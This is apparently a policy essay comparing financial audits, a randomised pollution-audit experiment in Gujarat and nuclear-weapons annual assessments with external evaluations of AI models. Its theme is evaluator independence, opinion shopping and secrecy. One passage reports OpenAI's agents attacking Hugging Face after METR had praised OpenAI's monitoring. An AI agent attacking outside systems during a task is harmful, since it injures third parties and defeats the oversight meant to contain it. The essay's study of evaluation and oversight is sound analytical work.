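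A missing audit report is also easy to notice. Unlike the investors in Dye's model, Larkfield's investors know that the company must have an auditor, and they know when its annual report is due. If the company files that report without an acceptable audit opinion, the SEC treats the filing as deficient and late.

The law also limits managers' influence over the auditor. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 15*, makes an audit committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and setting its fees. It bans the auditor from selling the same client certain other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. The partner in charge can audit the same company for at most five years in a row. However, Larkfield still pays its auditor, and the auditor still wants to keep the work.

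### When confidentiality gives way

A duty of confidentiality doesn't prevent an auditor from publishing its opinion and the reasons for it. Larkfield's customer contracts can stay private, but readers will learn that the company overvalued its scanners.

Section 10A deals with suspected illegal acts, such as Larkfield's finance director inventing the $60 million of sales. The auditor first decides whether an illegal act has probably occurred, tells management and makes sure that the audit committee knows. It must then report its conclusions to the full board if three conditions hold:

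- the act materially affects the accounts;
- managers have not dealt with it properly and in good time, and the board has not made them do so;
- the auditor expects this failure to justify a non-standard report or its own resignation.

The board has one business day after receiving the report to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. The auditor may also resign, but it still has to send the report.

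Private parties can't successfully sue the audit firm over the findings in this report, but the SEC can fine the firm for wilfully failing to send it. An AI evaluator has no duty to send such a report, and the federal trade-secret immunity would protect its employees but not the organisation.

Section 10A doesn't require anyone to tell the public, so investors might hear about Larkfield's invented sales long after the SEC does. It also doesn't cover an honest disagreement about the value of old scanners, because misjudging their value isn't illegal.

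A listed company must tell the public when its auditor leaves. If Larkfield dismissed its auditor over the scanners, it would have to disclose the dismissal within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form that listed companies use to announce important events. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* warns that companies can't wait until their annual report to disclose the change. The same rule applies if the auditor resigns or declines to stand for reappointment.

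Larkfield would have to say who ended the relationship and whether its audit committee or board had approved or recommended the change. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it would also have to disclose any qualified or adverse opinion or disclaimer from the past two financial years. It would have to describe any disagreements that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the two sides hadn't resolved them. SEC staff explain that this covers disagreements during the past two financial years and the time since.

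Larkfield would have to ask its former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agreed with the company's account of events. If the auditor refused to write one, SEC staff say the company should disclose the refusal. Stachnik (2003) noted in *Report of Changes in Independent Accountants* that the accounting profession at the time also required auditors to notify the SEC themselves, so the regulator could learn of a departure even if the company failed to report it.

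### Why investors rarely see an adverse opinion on the accounts

American investors rarely see qualified or adverse opinions, because the SEC generally doesn't accept accounts that come with one. Under its *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), disclaimers, adverse opinions and qualified opinions on the accounts all fail to meet the SEC's requirements. A company can ask for a waiver before filing, but the SEC rarely grants one. Without a waiver, the filing counts as late, which can stop the company from using Form S-3, a quicker way to sell new shares.

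Companies have tested the limits of this policy. In *Accounting Series Release No. 115* (1970), the SEC complained about recent filings in which auditors had qualified their opinions over matters so significant that it seriously questioned whether the opinions met its rules.

Larkfield therefore has a strong reason to settle the dispute over its scanners before it files. If it accepts the auditor's valuation, it reports a profit of $16 million and gets an unqualified opinion, and readers never learn that its managers wanted to report $20 million. If the auditor gives way instead, Larkfield reports $20 million and gets the same opinion. Readers can't tell from the opinion which side gave way, so the rarity of adverse opinions is not evidence that auditors and clients agree, or that auditors are weak.

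The SEC does accept accounts with a going-concern statement, provided the company prominently discloses its difficulties and has a viable plan to overcome them. This makes sense because Larkfield can correct the value of its scanners by changing a number in its accounts, but it can't remove a $50 million loan that way.

Investors can also see adverse opinions on internal control, the checks a company uses to prevent or catch errors in its accounts. Suppose one Larkfield manager could record and approve a sale alone. If that could easily let a material error into the accounts undetected, the auditor would have to give an adverse opinion on the controls, even if every sale that year was genuine. Under the SEC rule that CustomsMobile reproduces, an opinion on controls must be either unqualified or adverse, except in rare cases where the auditor couldn't do enough work to reach one.

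This second opinion is required mainly for larger listed companies, and a company doesn't need it to sell shares to the public for the first time. The opinion covers the controls at the end of the financial year, so a company that fixes a weakness before then can avoid an adverse opinion.

### How AI evaluation compares

These rules apply to a listed AI developer's accounts but not to its risk reports. The table compares audits of listed companies' accounts with external evaluations of AI models.

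| Feature | Audit of a US listed company | External AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No, though developers that sign the EU Code's safety chapter must usually use outside evaluators |
| Must the reviewer state a conclusion? | Yes, or state that it can't reach one | No, though METR often does |
| Is there standard wording? | Yes | No; METR has its own grades for the issues it raises |
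| Who sets the criteria? | Public accounting rules apply to every company | Developers mostly set their own risk thresholds |
| Can the client block or cut the text? | No | It depends on the contract |
| Would readers notice a missing report? | Yes | Rarely |
| Must the reviewer report suspected illegal acts? | Yes, to the company and sometimes to the SEC | No |
| Must anyone disclose the reviewer's departure? | Yes, within four business days | No; METR's pilot allowed silent exits |
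| Who pays? | The client | Donors, governments or the developer |

METR is more independent than a financial auditor in one respect, since it refuses developers' money. Accenture is less independent than an auditor. When judging an auditor's independence, the SEC considers whether the auditor's other dealings with the client create a mutual or conflicting interest. Accenture would probably fail a similar test, because it has invested jointly with Anthropic in a centre that designs Claude products.

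AI evaluation's lack of common criteria may be the hardest problem to fix. Larkfield's records are confidential but the accounting rules are public, so a reader who sees an adverse opinion knows what the company failed to do. When OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below its "High" threshold, it didn't tell even METR exactly where that threshold was. If an AI evaluator issued an "adverse opinion", readers wouldn't know what standard the developer had failed to meet.

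The external assessment planned under the White House Accord is closer to an audit of internal control than to an audit of the accounts, because the assessor judges whether a company's safety controls work. The SEC requires the auditor's opinion on a company's financial controls to be clear and public, but the accord doesn't require the assessment to be published.

METR's warnings that it had too little evidence about GPT-4, o1-preview and o3 were roughly equivalent to an auditor's disclaimer of opinion. The SEC would have rejected accounts with such a disclaimer, but OpenAI could launch all three models without a firmer conclusion from METR.

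However, a regulator that rejects unfavourable opinions gives both sides a reason to settle their disputes in private. METR's May 2026 criticism of Anthropic's employee survey most resembles an opinion qualified for inadequate disclosure, because METR accepted the conclusion but thought the published evidence didn't support it. A listed company would have had to resolve such an objection before filing its accounts, and investors might never have heard about it. Anthropic faced no such deadline or penalty, and the public could read METR's objections.

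## Whether auditors paid by their clients do dissent

American investors rarely see an adverse opinion on a company's accounts, but they often see a going-concern statement, in which the auditor expresses substantial doubt that its client will survive. Investors and regulators want these early warnings, but companies typically don't welcome them, according to *Auditor Going Concern Reporting* (2021), a review of research from around the world. The statements are a good test of whether auditors dissent, because anyone can check later whether the company failed.

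### How often auditors warn, and how often the company fails

Ideagen's *Going concern opinions* covers more than 6,700 American annual reports for the 2025 financial year. Auditors put a going-concern warning in 19.6% of them, or roughly 1,300. The rate was 18.5% in 2020 and 24.3% in 2022, according to the *2023 Going Concerns Report* (2023). The 2022 peak came partly from shell companies that raise money to buy another business and usually have to return the money if they miss a deadline. These shells received 87% of the finance industry's warnings that year, and a warning about one may mean only that its deadline is close.

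Auditors of Australian-listed companies also issue many warnings. In 2025 they flagged 28% of those outside mining, up from one in five in 2021, Black reports in *More firms risk failing than during COVID era*.

The American warnings go mostly to small companies, so most of this dissent concerns clients that pay modest fees. Auditors gave a warning to 36% of small listed companies but only 0.3% of the largest. Large companies are much less likely to run out of money, so the gap doesn't mean that auditors are afraid of them.

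*Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson, Fargher and colleagues, 2013) summarised the older evidence on the accuracy of auditors' warnings. About 60% of the American companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2010 had received a going-concern statement in their last audit report. Auditors therefore missed, or kept quiet about, roughly four in ten of these failures. Of all the companies that received such a statement, 80–90% survived at least another year.

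A later study found similar results for companies that failed. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes research by Jong-Hag Choi and colleagues on about 3,560 distressed companies, 142 of which filed for bankruptcy. One group of companies had chosen auditors more likely to spare them a warning. Auditors had warned about 55% of the bankrupt companies in that group and 81% of those in the other. If each group's share of the bankruptcies matched its share of the whole sample, auditors had warned about roughly two-thirds of the companies that failed.

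Recent American data also suggest that most companies survive a warning. More than 70% of the warnings for 2025 went to companies that had received one the year before, so those companies were still in business a year later. Some companies left the data because they merged or stopped being listed, not because they failed. When companies leave the data, the trend can also look better than it is. The number of warnings peaked at 2,853 in 2008, during the financial crisis, and Accounting Today reports a fall of 31% over the past two decades. But when the number fell in 2014, an analyst found that most of the drop came from companies with warnings leaving the data.

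An auditor isn't necessarily mistaken when it warns that a client might fail and the client survives. Suppose an auditor warns investors whenever it sees a 20% chance of failure, and its estimates are accurate. Four out of five of those clients will survive, and their managers can all say the auditor was wrong.

### What a warning costs the auditor

An auditor that issues a warning is more likely to lose the client. Carey, Geiger and O'Connell (2008) compared Australian companies that had just received their first going-concern statement with similarly distressed companies that hadn't, and found that the first group changed auditors more often. Some of the companies that switched may have wanted a cheaper auditor or a fresh start. Others may have been opinion shopping, choosing an auditor to avoid an unfavourable opinion.

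Early American studies concluded that opinion shopping didn't work, because a company's new auditor was generally no more lenient than the old one. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that the studies should have compared the opinion a company got with the one it would have got by making the opposite choice about whether to switch auditors, since a company in serious trouble will probably get a bad opinion from anyone.

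Nobody can observe the opinion that a company would have got from an auditor it didn't use, so Lennox estimated it. He used data on companies that kept their auditors as well as those that switched. From these he worked out how the chance of an unfavourable opinion varied with the company's finances, its previous opinion and whether its auditor was new. He could then calculate two probabilities for each company:

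P₀ = the chance of an unfavourable opinion if the company keeps its auditor

P₁ = the chance of an unfavourable opinion if it hires a new one

A company that is opinion shopping dismisses its auditor when a new one would be less likely to give it an unfavourable opinion, and otherwise keeps it. Lennox tested whether companies were more likely to switch auditors when this difference in likelihood was larger, and found that British companies were.

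Suppose Larkfield, the fictional scanner company, received a going-concern statement last year. Its current auditor has a 70% chance of repeating the statement, while a new one would have a 50% chance of issuing it. Larkfield switches, and the new auditor issues the statement anyway. A researcher who compared the two opinions would see no benefit from switching, although Larkfield had cut its risk of receiving the statement by 20 percentage points. The researcher would also miss a company that kept a lenient auditor because a new one would probably be stricter.

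The method uses what happened to companies that switched auditors to estimate what would have happened to similar companies if they had switched too. This is a weakness because the two groups may differ in ways that don't appear in their accounts. For example, a manager may know that the current auditor has just found something alarming.

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998, using data on 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals. American companies had to announce dismissals promptly and disclose recent disagreements, whereas British companies didn't have to notify the London Stock Exchange of a change of auditor. The American rules should have made shopping harder, but Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of dismissals, or about 140 of the 828.

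These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others. A company might wait to better predict its current auditor's opinion, to give the new auditor less time to find problems, or because finding a compliant auditor takes time.

Audit committees were more likely to disapprove of a dismissal motivated by opinion shopping. The companies dismissed the auditors anyway, and independent directors were more likely to leave the committees that had objected. Lennox couldn't tell whether managers had pushed them out or they had resigned in protest. Either way, the companies lost directors who might have supported the next auditor.

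Choi and colleagues classified 57% of the distressed companies they studied as opinion shoppers. Of these, 16% received going-concern warnings, compared with 28% of the others. They counted a company as a shopper if their model predicted that its decision to keep or replace its auditor would help it avoid a warning. A company that decided by tossing a coin would be counted as a shopper half the time, so 57% is a poor measure of how many managers were trying to avoid a warning.

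The findings on bankruptcies are more worrying. Among the companies that later failed, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others. Shoppers that switched auditors also misstated their accounts more often than other companies did, but shoppers that kept their auditors did not. The researchers suggest that a new auditor is easier to pressure because it hasn't yet recovered the cost of learning the client's business.

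Other studies differ on companies' motives. DeFond and Zhang found that companies that switch auditors look for ones who will let them change accounting estimates to suit managers' targets. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) looked at American companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2017. Some of these companies also avoided warnings, but they tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy and chose offices that rarely gave false alarms. They may have been looking for a more accurate auditor, which would not harm investors.

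How companies shop for audit opinions also varies by country. In Spain, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found that companies got more favorable opinions by switching audit firms, but not by changing partners within the same firm.

### Why auditors warn anyway

If auditors feared losing money, they would be most reluctant to warn about the clients that pay them most. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) tested this soon after American companies had to start disclosing what they paid their auditors. The paper focused mainly on fees for other services, such as consulting, because critics thought these lucrative contracts bought auditors' silence.

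The researchers found no significant link between these fees and the likelihood of a going-concern statement. They found no link for audit fees or total fees either. The result held when they looked at whether fees were unexpectedly high and allowed for the possibility that a company's fees and its audit opinion affected each other. They concluded that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by pleasing a client.

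This explanation is plausible because investors in a failed company can read the auditor's clean opinion and sue. A distressed client may also soon go bankrupt, so it offers the auditor little of the future profit that weakens independence in DeAngelo's model. Auditors may therefore have less to lose from issuing a going-concern statement than from many other forms of dissent.

DeFond and colleagues' result is also compatible with opinion shopping. If auditors are all honest but some are stricter than others, a company can improve its chances of a favorable opinion by moving from a strict auditor to a lenient one. Lenient auditors would then gain clients over time, even if no auditor gave better opinions for higher fees or changed an opinion under pressure.

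Averages across many distressed companies are also weak evidence of how an auditor treats one extremely valuable client. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest audit firms, earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen gave clean opinions on accounts that greatly overstated Enron's profits. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and in 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

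Even a grave threat to its reputation didn't make Andersen speak up in time. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Until then, accounting firms had reviewed the quality of one another's work. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) describes how the Act led to independent inspections by the PCAOB, which replaced these reviews. Companies continued to pay their own auditors under the Act.

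The scandal seems to have made auditors more cautious, but only briefly. An early study found that auditors became more willing to warn about the clients they depended on most. *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity* extended the data to 2011 and found little link between dependence and warnings after 2003. Choi and colleagues found that opinion shopping also dropped sharply from 2004 to 2006 and then returned to its earlier level.

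### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Studies of American auditors can't easily isolate the effect of client payment, because nearly every listed company pays its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment in which they worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change this arrangement at random.

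Since 1996, a court order had required the state's dirtier industrial plants to have an environmental audit every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, but the regulator could strike off a dishonest one, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row.

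Everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but doing one honestly cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this type of audit. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

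- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. At 45,000 rupees, it covered the cost of proper measurements and a small profit.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

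The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

At plants that chose their own auditors, 73% of the reported readings for fine particles in boiler smoke were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The engineers found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors seem to have been making up numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

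| Result | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors reported as just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some cheating continued. Auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the engineers found.

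Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more violations at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

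Honest reports didn't make many more plants comply with the law. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, for whom an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

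The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool and the repeated readings together, so how much each contributed to the improvement is unknown. They argue that each part would probably have failed alone, because a higher fee without checks would make cheating more profitable, and auditors who were checked but not randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency.

The accuracy bonus started later than the other changes in the new system, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This evidence is weaker than a randomized comparison because the bonus began at every plant in the system at the same time.

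The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the engineers. The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Even so, the experiment is probably the best available evidence that how auditors are hired and paid affects whether they tell the truth.

### Whether a warning causes the failure it predicts

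Auditors have a good reason to hesitate over a going-concern statement, because it might cause the failure of a company that would otherwise have survived. If Larkfield's auditor expresses doubt about the company's future, the bank may refuse to extend its loan, suppliers may demand cash, and hospitals may stop ordering its scanners, which they expect to need repairs for ten years.

The evidence is mixed on whether an auditor's warning makes a company more likely to fail. Companies that receive a warning do fail more often than others, but auditors warn about the weakest companies, so a fair test has to compare companies that are equally weak. Carey, Geiger and O'Connell did this in Australia and found no sign that a first warning made failure more likely. A study of Belgian companies did find such an effect.

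*Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions* (Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) used a statistical model to separate auditors' ability to predict bankruptcy from any effect of the warning itself. It estimated that a warning raised an American company's chance of bankruptcy by less than one percentage point on average. At that rate, the roughly 1,300 warnings for 2025 would cause fewer than 13 bankruptcies.

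The effects could be much larger than average on companies like Larkfield that depend on one lender's confidence. But silence can also harm investors and suppliers, who may keep putting money into a company that its auditor privately expects to fail. The fear of causing a failure is a good reason for an auditor to check its evidence carefully, but not to keep a well-founded doubt private.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

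Auditors have published thousands of unwelcome conclusions about the clients who pay them, so payment by a developer wouldn't by itself make an AI evaluator's report worthless. But auditors work under rules that require them to state a conclusion, and investors can sue them for staying silent. An AI evaluator that keeps quiet about a dangerous model faces no comparable threat. DeFond and colleagues' explanation for auditors' honesty therefore gives little reason to expect the same honesty from AI evaluators.

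The clients also differ. Auditors usually issue going-concern statements about small companies that may fail before paying next year's fee. AI developers are among the richest and fastest-growing companies in the world, more like Enron in 2000 than a struggling biotechnology company, so an evaluator that offends one has far more future work to lose.

Opinion shopping probably carries over well from auditing to AI evaluation. Two honest evaluators can use different tests and need different amounts of evidence before they call a model dangerous, so a developer can choose the more favorable one without pressuring either. The developer would also be harder to catch than a listed company, which has to announce a change of auditor. If new auditors are the easiest to pressure, new AI evaluators deserve particular attention. These are the firms whose reports Anthropic said it kept a right to approve.

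The biggest difference between auditors and AI evaluators is that no event like bankruptcy shows whether an AI evaluator was right. Bankruptcies are public, dated and fairly common, so researchers can calculate that auditors warned about roughly 60% of failing companies. Nobody can calculate the same figure for AI evaluators. If an evaluator wrongly says that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, the mistake may stay hidden for years because nobody with bad intentions happens to try.

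Accidents occasionally let readers check an evaluator's judgement. METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring less than three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so readers could reconsider that assessment. But a few incidents can't establish an evaluator's error rate. They can also reveal only excessive optimism, because a warning about a model may have been right even if the model never causes harm.

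An accurate warning about an AI model may prevent the harm that would have shown it was correct. An auditor's going-concern statement might push a company towards the failure it predicts, but a warning about a model should make the predicted harm less likely, because the developer can retrain the model, add safeguards or delay the launch. If no harm follows, an evaluator that prevented it looks the same as one that raised a false alarm.

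The Gujarat experiment offers a partial solution to this problem, because the engineers measured the pollution again instead of waiting for someone to fall ill from it. A second evaluator could repeat tests of an AI model, such as a test of whether it can guide a novice through a laboratory step, if the developer provided the same version, tools and instructions. This would catch careless or dishonest measurements. It would help much less in checking a judgement that the overall risk is low, because two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about the risk.

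Repeating a fifth of the tests, as in Gujarat, would also reveal very little to the public about any one evaluator. METR listed 12 evaluations it did in partnership with developers over three and a half years, and a fifth of those is two or three. With so few reports, a second evaluator would have to check nearly all of them.

Random assignment would be harder still. Gujarat had dozens of qualified audit firms for its 473 plants, whereas AI has a handful of developers and few evaluators that can both run the tests and protect the secrets. Constantly changing evaluators would also lose what each had learned about a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to get to know a client, and these might suit AI better.

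A central pool of money is more feasible, and Anthropic has said it would prefer one to paying Accenture directly. However, the plants in Gujarat also had to accept the auditor assigned to them. If developers could still choose which evaluators to let in, an evaluator paid from a pool would still have to worry about losing access, though not about losing its fee. METR, which takes no money from developers, is already in that position.

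## Dissent reported in secret to officials

American nuclear weapons scientists can't publish their doubts about a warhead, because most of what they know about it is classified. But the law requires the heads of their laboratories to report each year on every type of weapon to officials with the power to act, and the public never sees these reports.

Three national laboratories do most of the scientific work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which are old rivals, design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, oversees all three. The United States stopped nuclear explosive tests in 1992, so the scientists judge ageing warheads from old test data, computer simulations and smaller experiments, and they can't settle disagreements by detonating a warhead.

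### How the annual assessment works

President Clinton ordered the annual reports in August 1995, when he announced that the United States would negotiate a treaty banning nuclear tests. He reserved the right to leave the treaty and resume testing if his officials lost confidence in a critical weapon. Congress wrote the assessment into law in 2002, as 50 U.S.C. 2525. The law has since moved to title 10 of the U.S. Code, as *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*.

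Shalles (2020), in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, describes the yearly cycle at Los Alamos.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | NNSA tells the director what the reports must cover |
| February | The director sets up a "red team" of experts from all three laboratories to challenge the assessments |
| March to July | Staff draft a technical report on each weapon; the other laboratories, NNSA and military officers comment on a draft |
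| August | The red team reports to the director, and teams from Livermore present their own assessments of four Los Alamos weapons |
| By 30 September | The director signs a letter to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense and the Nuclear Weapons Council, which links their departments |
| By 1 December | The head of Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces, signs a separate letter after advice from retired weapons experts |
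| By 1 February | The two Secretaries send all the letters to the President |
| By 15 March | The President sends them to Congress |

In the letter, the director must say whether any problem makes an underground nuclear test necessary and, if so, which test. The director must also list any tests that would be useful but not essential, and anything that makes it harder to judge the weapons accurately. Under a similar rule, an AI evaluator that had too little time with a model would have to report it.

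The law requires the Secretaries to forward each letter "without change", though they and the President can attach comments and their own conclusions. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence* also describes the letters as reaching the President "unaltered". If the President doesn't send them to Congress on time, the laboratory heads and the head of Strategic Command must brief the defence committees themselves by 30 March. Congress added this requirement in 2013, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code. Another provision of the U.S. Code forbids anyone, including the President's representatives, from stopping a director from giving professional views on the stockpile to the President or Congress.

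Under the U.S. Code's *Reports on critical difficulties at national security laboratories*, directors must also tell NNSA's head about any difficulty that significantly affects confidence in a weapon as soon as practicable, without waiting for the annual letter. NNSA's head then has ten days to pass the report on. An earlier version of the U.S. Code lists the recipients as the defence committees, both Secretaries and the President.

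These rules protect the director's letter much better than they protect a dissenting scientist. The red team answers to the director, who is required to give officials only a "concise summary" and a discussion of its findings. The Livermore teams brief the director in August, but their written reports arrive in December, after the director has signed the letter. A red-team member who thinks a warhead is defective therefore depends on the director to pass the objection on fairly. NNSA also comments on drafts of the technical reports, which gives it a chance to soften them.

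The directors are also not fully independent of the officials they report to, since a private company runs Los Alamos under a contract with NNSA. The law requires the submissions to be "in classified form only", so outsiders can't tell how often a director has raised a serious doubt or what happened next.

### How the laboratories challenge one another

The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) examined how well this internal criticism works. Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them entirely in-house. In the most demanding reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore assessed each other's weapons. The visiting team used its own computer models, because no single model is reliable enough, and reported directly to the director who had asked for the review.

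Privacy seems to have made these reviews more constructive. The results went only to the director, and no funding depended on them. By contrast, when the two laboratories competed to design a new warhead, each team had to criticise the other's design in a large meeting that included defence officials. Both designs improved, but the experience left the laboratories with a lasting mistrust of NNSA.

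Outsiders made some of the most useful discoveries. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found a mathematical error that Sandia's own reviewers had missed in the safety design of a warhead's arming and firing system. The US Air Force then made changes. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study ageing plutonium, and both design laboratories adopted it. The National Academies warned that a panel of only insiders may be too close to the work to notice subtle weaknesses.

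The problems reviewers found weren't always fixed. Sometimes the Air Force or Navy didn't take the action reviewers had recommended, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. In one case, reviewers found a component deteriorating but didn't have strong enough evidence to persuade the production team to pay for a thorough repair.

The study called peer review at the laboratories "healthy and robust" and found no clear case in which it had missed a problem. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the laboratories supplied many of the examples and, without nuclear tests, a flaw that every reviewer missed could stay hidden for decades. The study also found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course, which it attributed partly to the quality of the laboratories' work and partly to designers finding their own mistakes while preparing for a review.

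At a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016), study co-chair Paul Peercy said that every member of the study committee agreed with the report, but that some of the scientists who had reviewed it did not fully support its conclusions. Representative Jim Cooper asked to see the reviewers' comments and learned that the Academies keep them confidential. The other co-chair, Jill Dahlburg, said she thought the committee had accommodated all the comments.

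### A secret study with a public summary

Congress can require officials to publish the conclusion of a secret review, as it did for a study of plutonium "pits", the cores that start the explosion in a nuclear weapon. Plutonium's radioactivity slowly damages it, and NNSA used the risk of ageing to argue for a new factory that could make 125 pits a year. The campaign group Nuclear Watch (2006) says NNSA had previously accepted a pit lifetime of 45 years. In 2004 the group asked Senator Jeff Bingaman for a law requiring an independent review with an unclassified report, and he got one passed.

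The review went to JASON, a group of independent scientists that has long advised the US government. Its members had access to the laboratories' classified work and finished their study in 2006. They concluded that most types of pit would last more than 100 years. Arms Control Wonk (2006) recorded that the laboratories' studies had estimated a minimum lifetime of 85 years or more for most pits. JASON therefore broadly agreed with the scientists it reviewed, but its conclusion badly undermined the agency's case for a large factory.

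Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, the longer public version, also explained the method. The margin M is how far a weapon's first stage exceeds the performance needed to set off the second, and U is the uncertainty. The weapon is acceptable while M is greater than U. If scientists understand the effects of ageing well, and the margin shrinks by an amount S each year, the lifetime T is approximately

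T = (M₀ − U₀)/S

where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new weapon. With an invented margin of 3, an uncertainty of 1 and a loss of 0.02 a year, the pit lasts 100 years. If the margin were only 1.5, it would last 25.

The public version didn't give these numbers for any actual warhead. It said that pits with expected lifetimes of 100 years or less had "clear mitigation paths", but didn't say which warheads contained them. Readers could follow the reasoning but had to trust JASON for the inputs. They were still better off than readers of METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, because the laboratories had an established method for turning measurements into a verdict.

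The American Physical Society noted that the finding cast doubt on the need for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that NNSA wanted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* said the finding should change the government's plans but probably wouldn't. Congress later cancelled the new warhead, though the JASON study provided only one of the arguments against it.

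JASON's later work was harder for the public to use because the group put its detailed findings in a secret appendix to a short letter, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress. In the letter, the group complained that the laboratories had not given studies of ageing enough priority over the previous decade, and urged the government to restart pit production quickly. NNSA agreed with the letter and began a ten-year research plan in 2021.

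JASON completed its next full study, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), in March 2026. On 15 July, NNSA provided the executive summary with the entire text blacked out, although the title page says "Unclassified". The exemption NNSA cited usually protects internal government deliberations, not military secrets. Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that the readable version came out on 7 August, while the full report remained secret. JASON had found that plutonium was ageing slowly and that the effects so far did not call the weapons' present performance into question. It still recommended establishing pit production in case of future problems.

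Liang thinks the finding may complicate NNSA's argument for large-scale pit production. This doesn't prove NNSA blacked out the text for that reason, but the readable version shows the text contained no obvious weapons secrets. An AI developer with the right to redact "any non-public information" could likewise black out an embarrassing conclusion.

### The W76 dispute

No law required a public version of the critics' argument about the W76 warhead. The W76, which submarines carry, was the most numerous weapon in the American arsenal in 2005, with about 1,500 of the 5,000 active warheads. Broad (2005) reported in *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War* that four scientists, three formerly at Los Alamos and one still there, thought the W76 might explode with far less force than intended.

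Their leader, the physicist Richard Morse, had joined a review of the W76 in 1996. The weapon's uranium case, in places not much thicker than a beer can, has to hold together for microseconds while radiation from a small atomic explosion ignites the fusion fuel. Morse believed that tiny irregularities would grow into turbulence and ruin the case before the fuel could ignite. He said that the laboratory soon "disinvited" him from the review.

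Morse and the other critics eventually presented their case to Everet Beckner, the NNSA official who oversaw the arsenal, at a secret meeting in March 2004. Morse called the meeting "a verbal mud-wrestling match" and said officials weren't candid. Beckner said the meeting and later analyses left him with "high confidence" in the weapon.

New Mexico newspapers began reporting the dispute that July. Days later, the director of Los Alamos scheduled a secret symposium on how radiation cases behave, possibly in response to the coverage. Lewis (2005), in *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, mentions published letters from both sides, including one by Morse.

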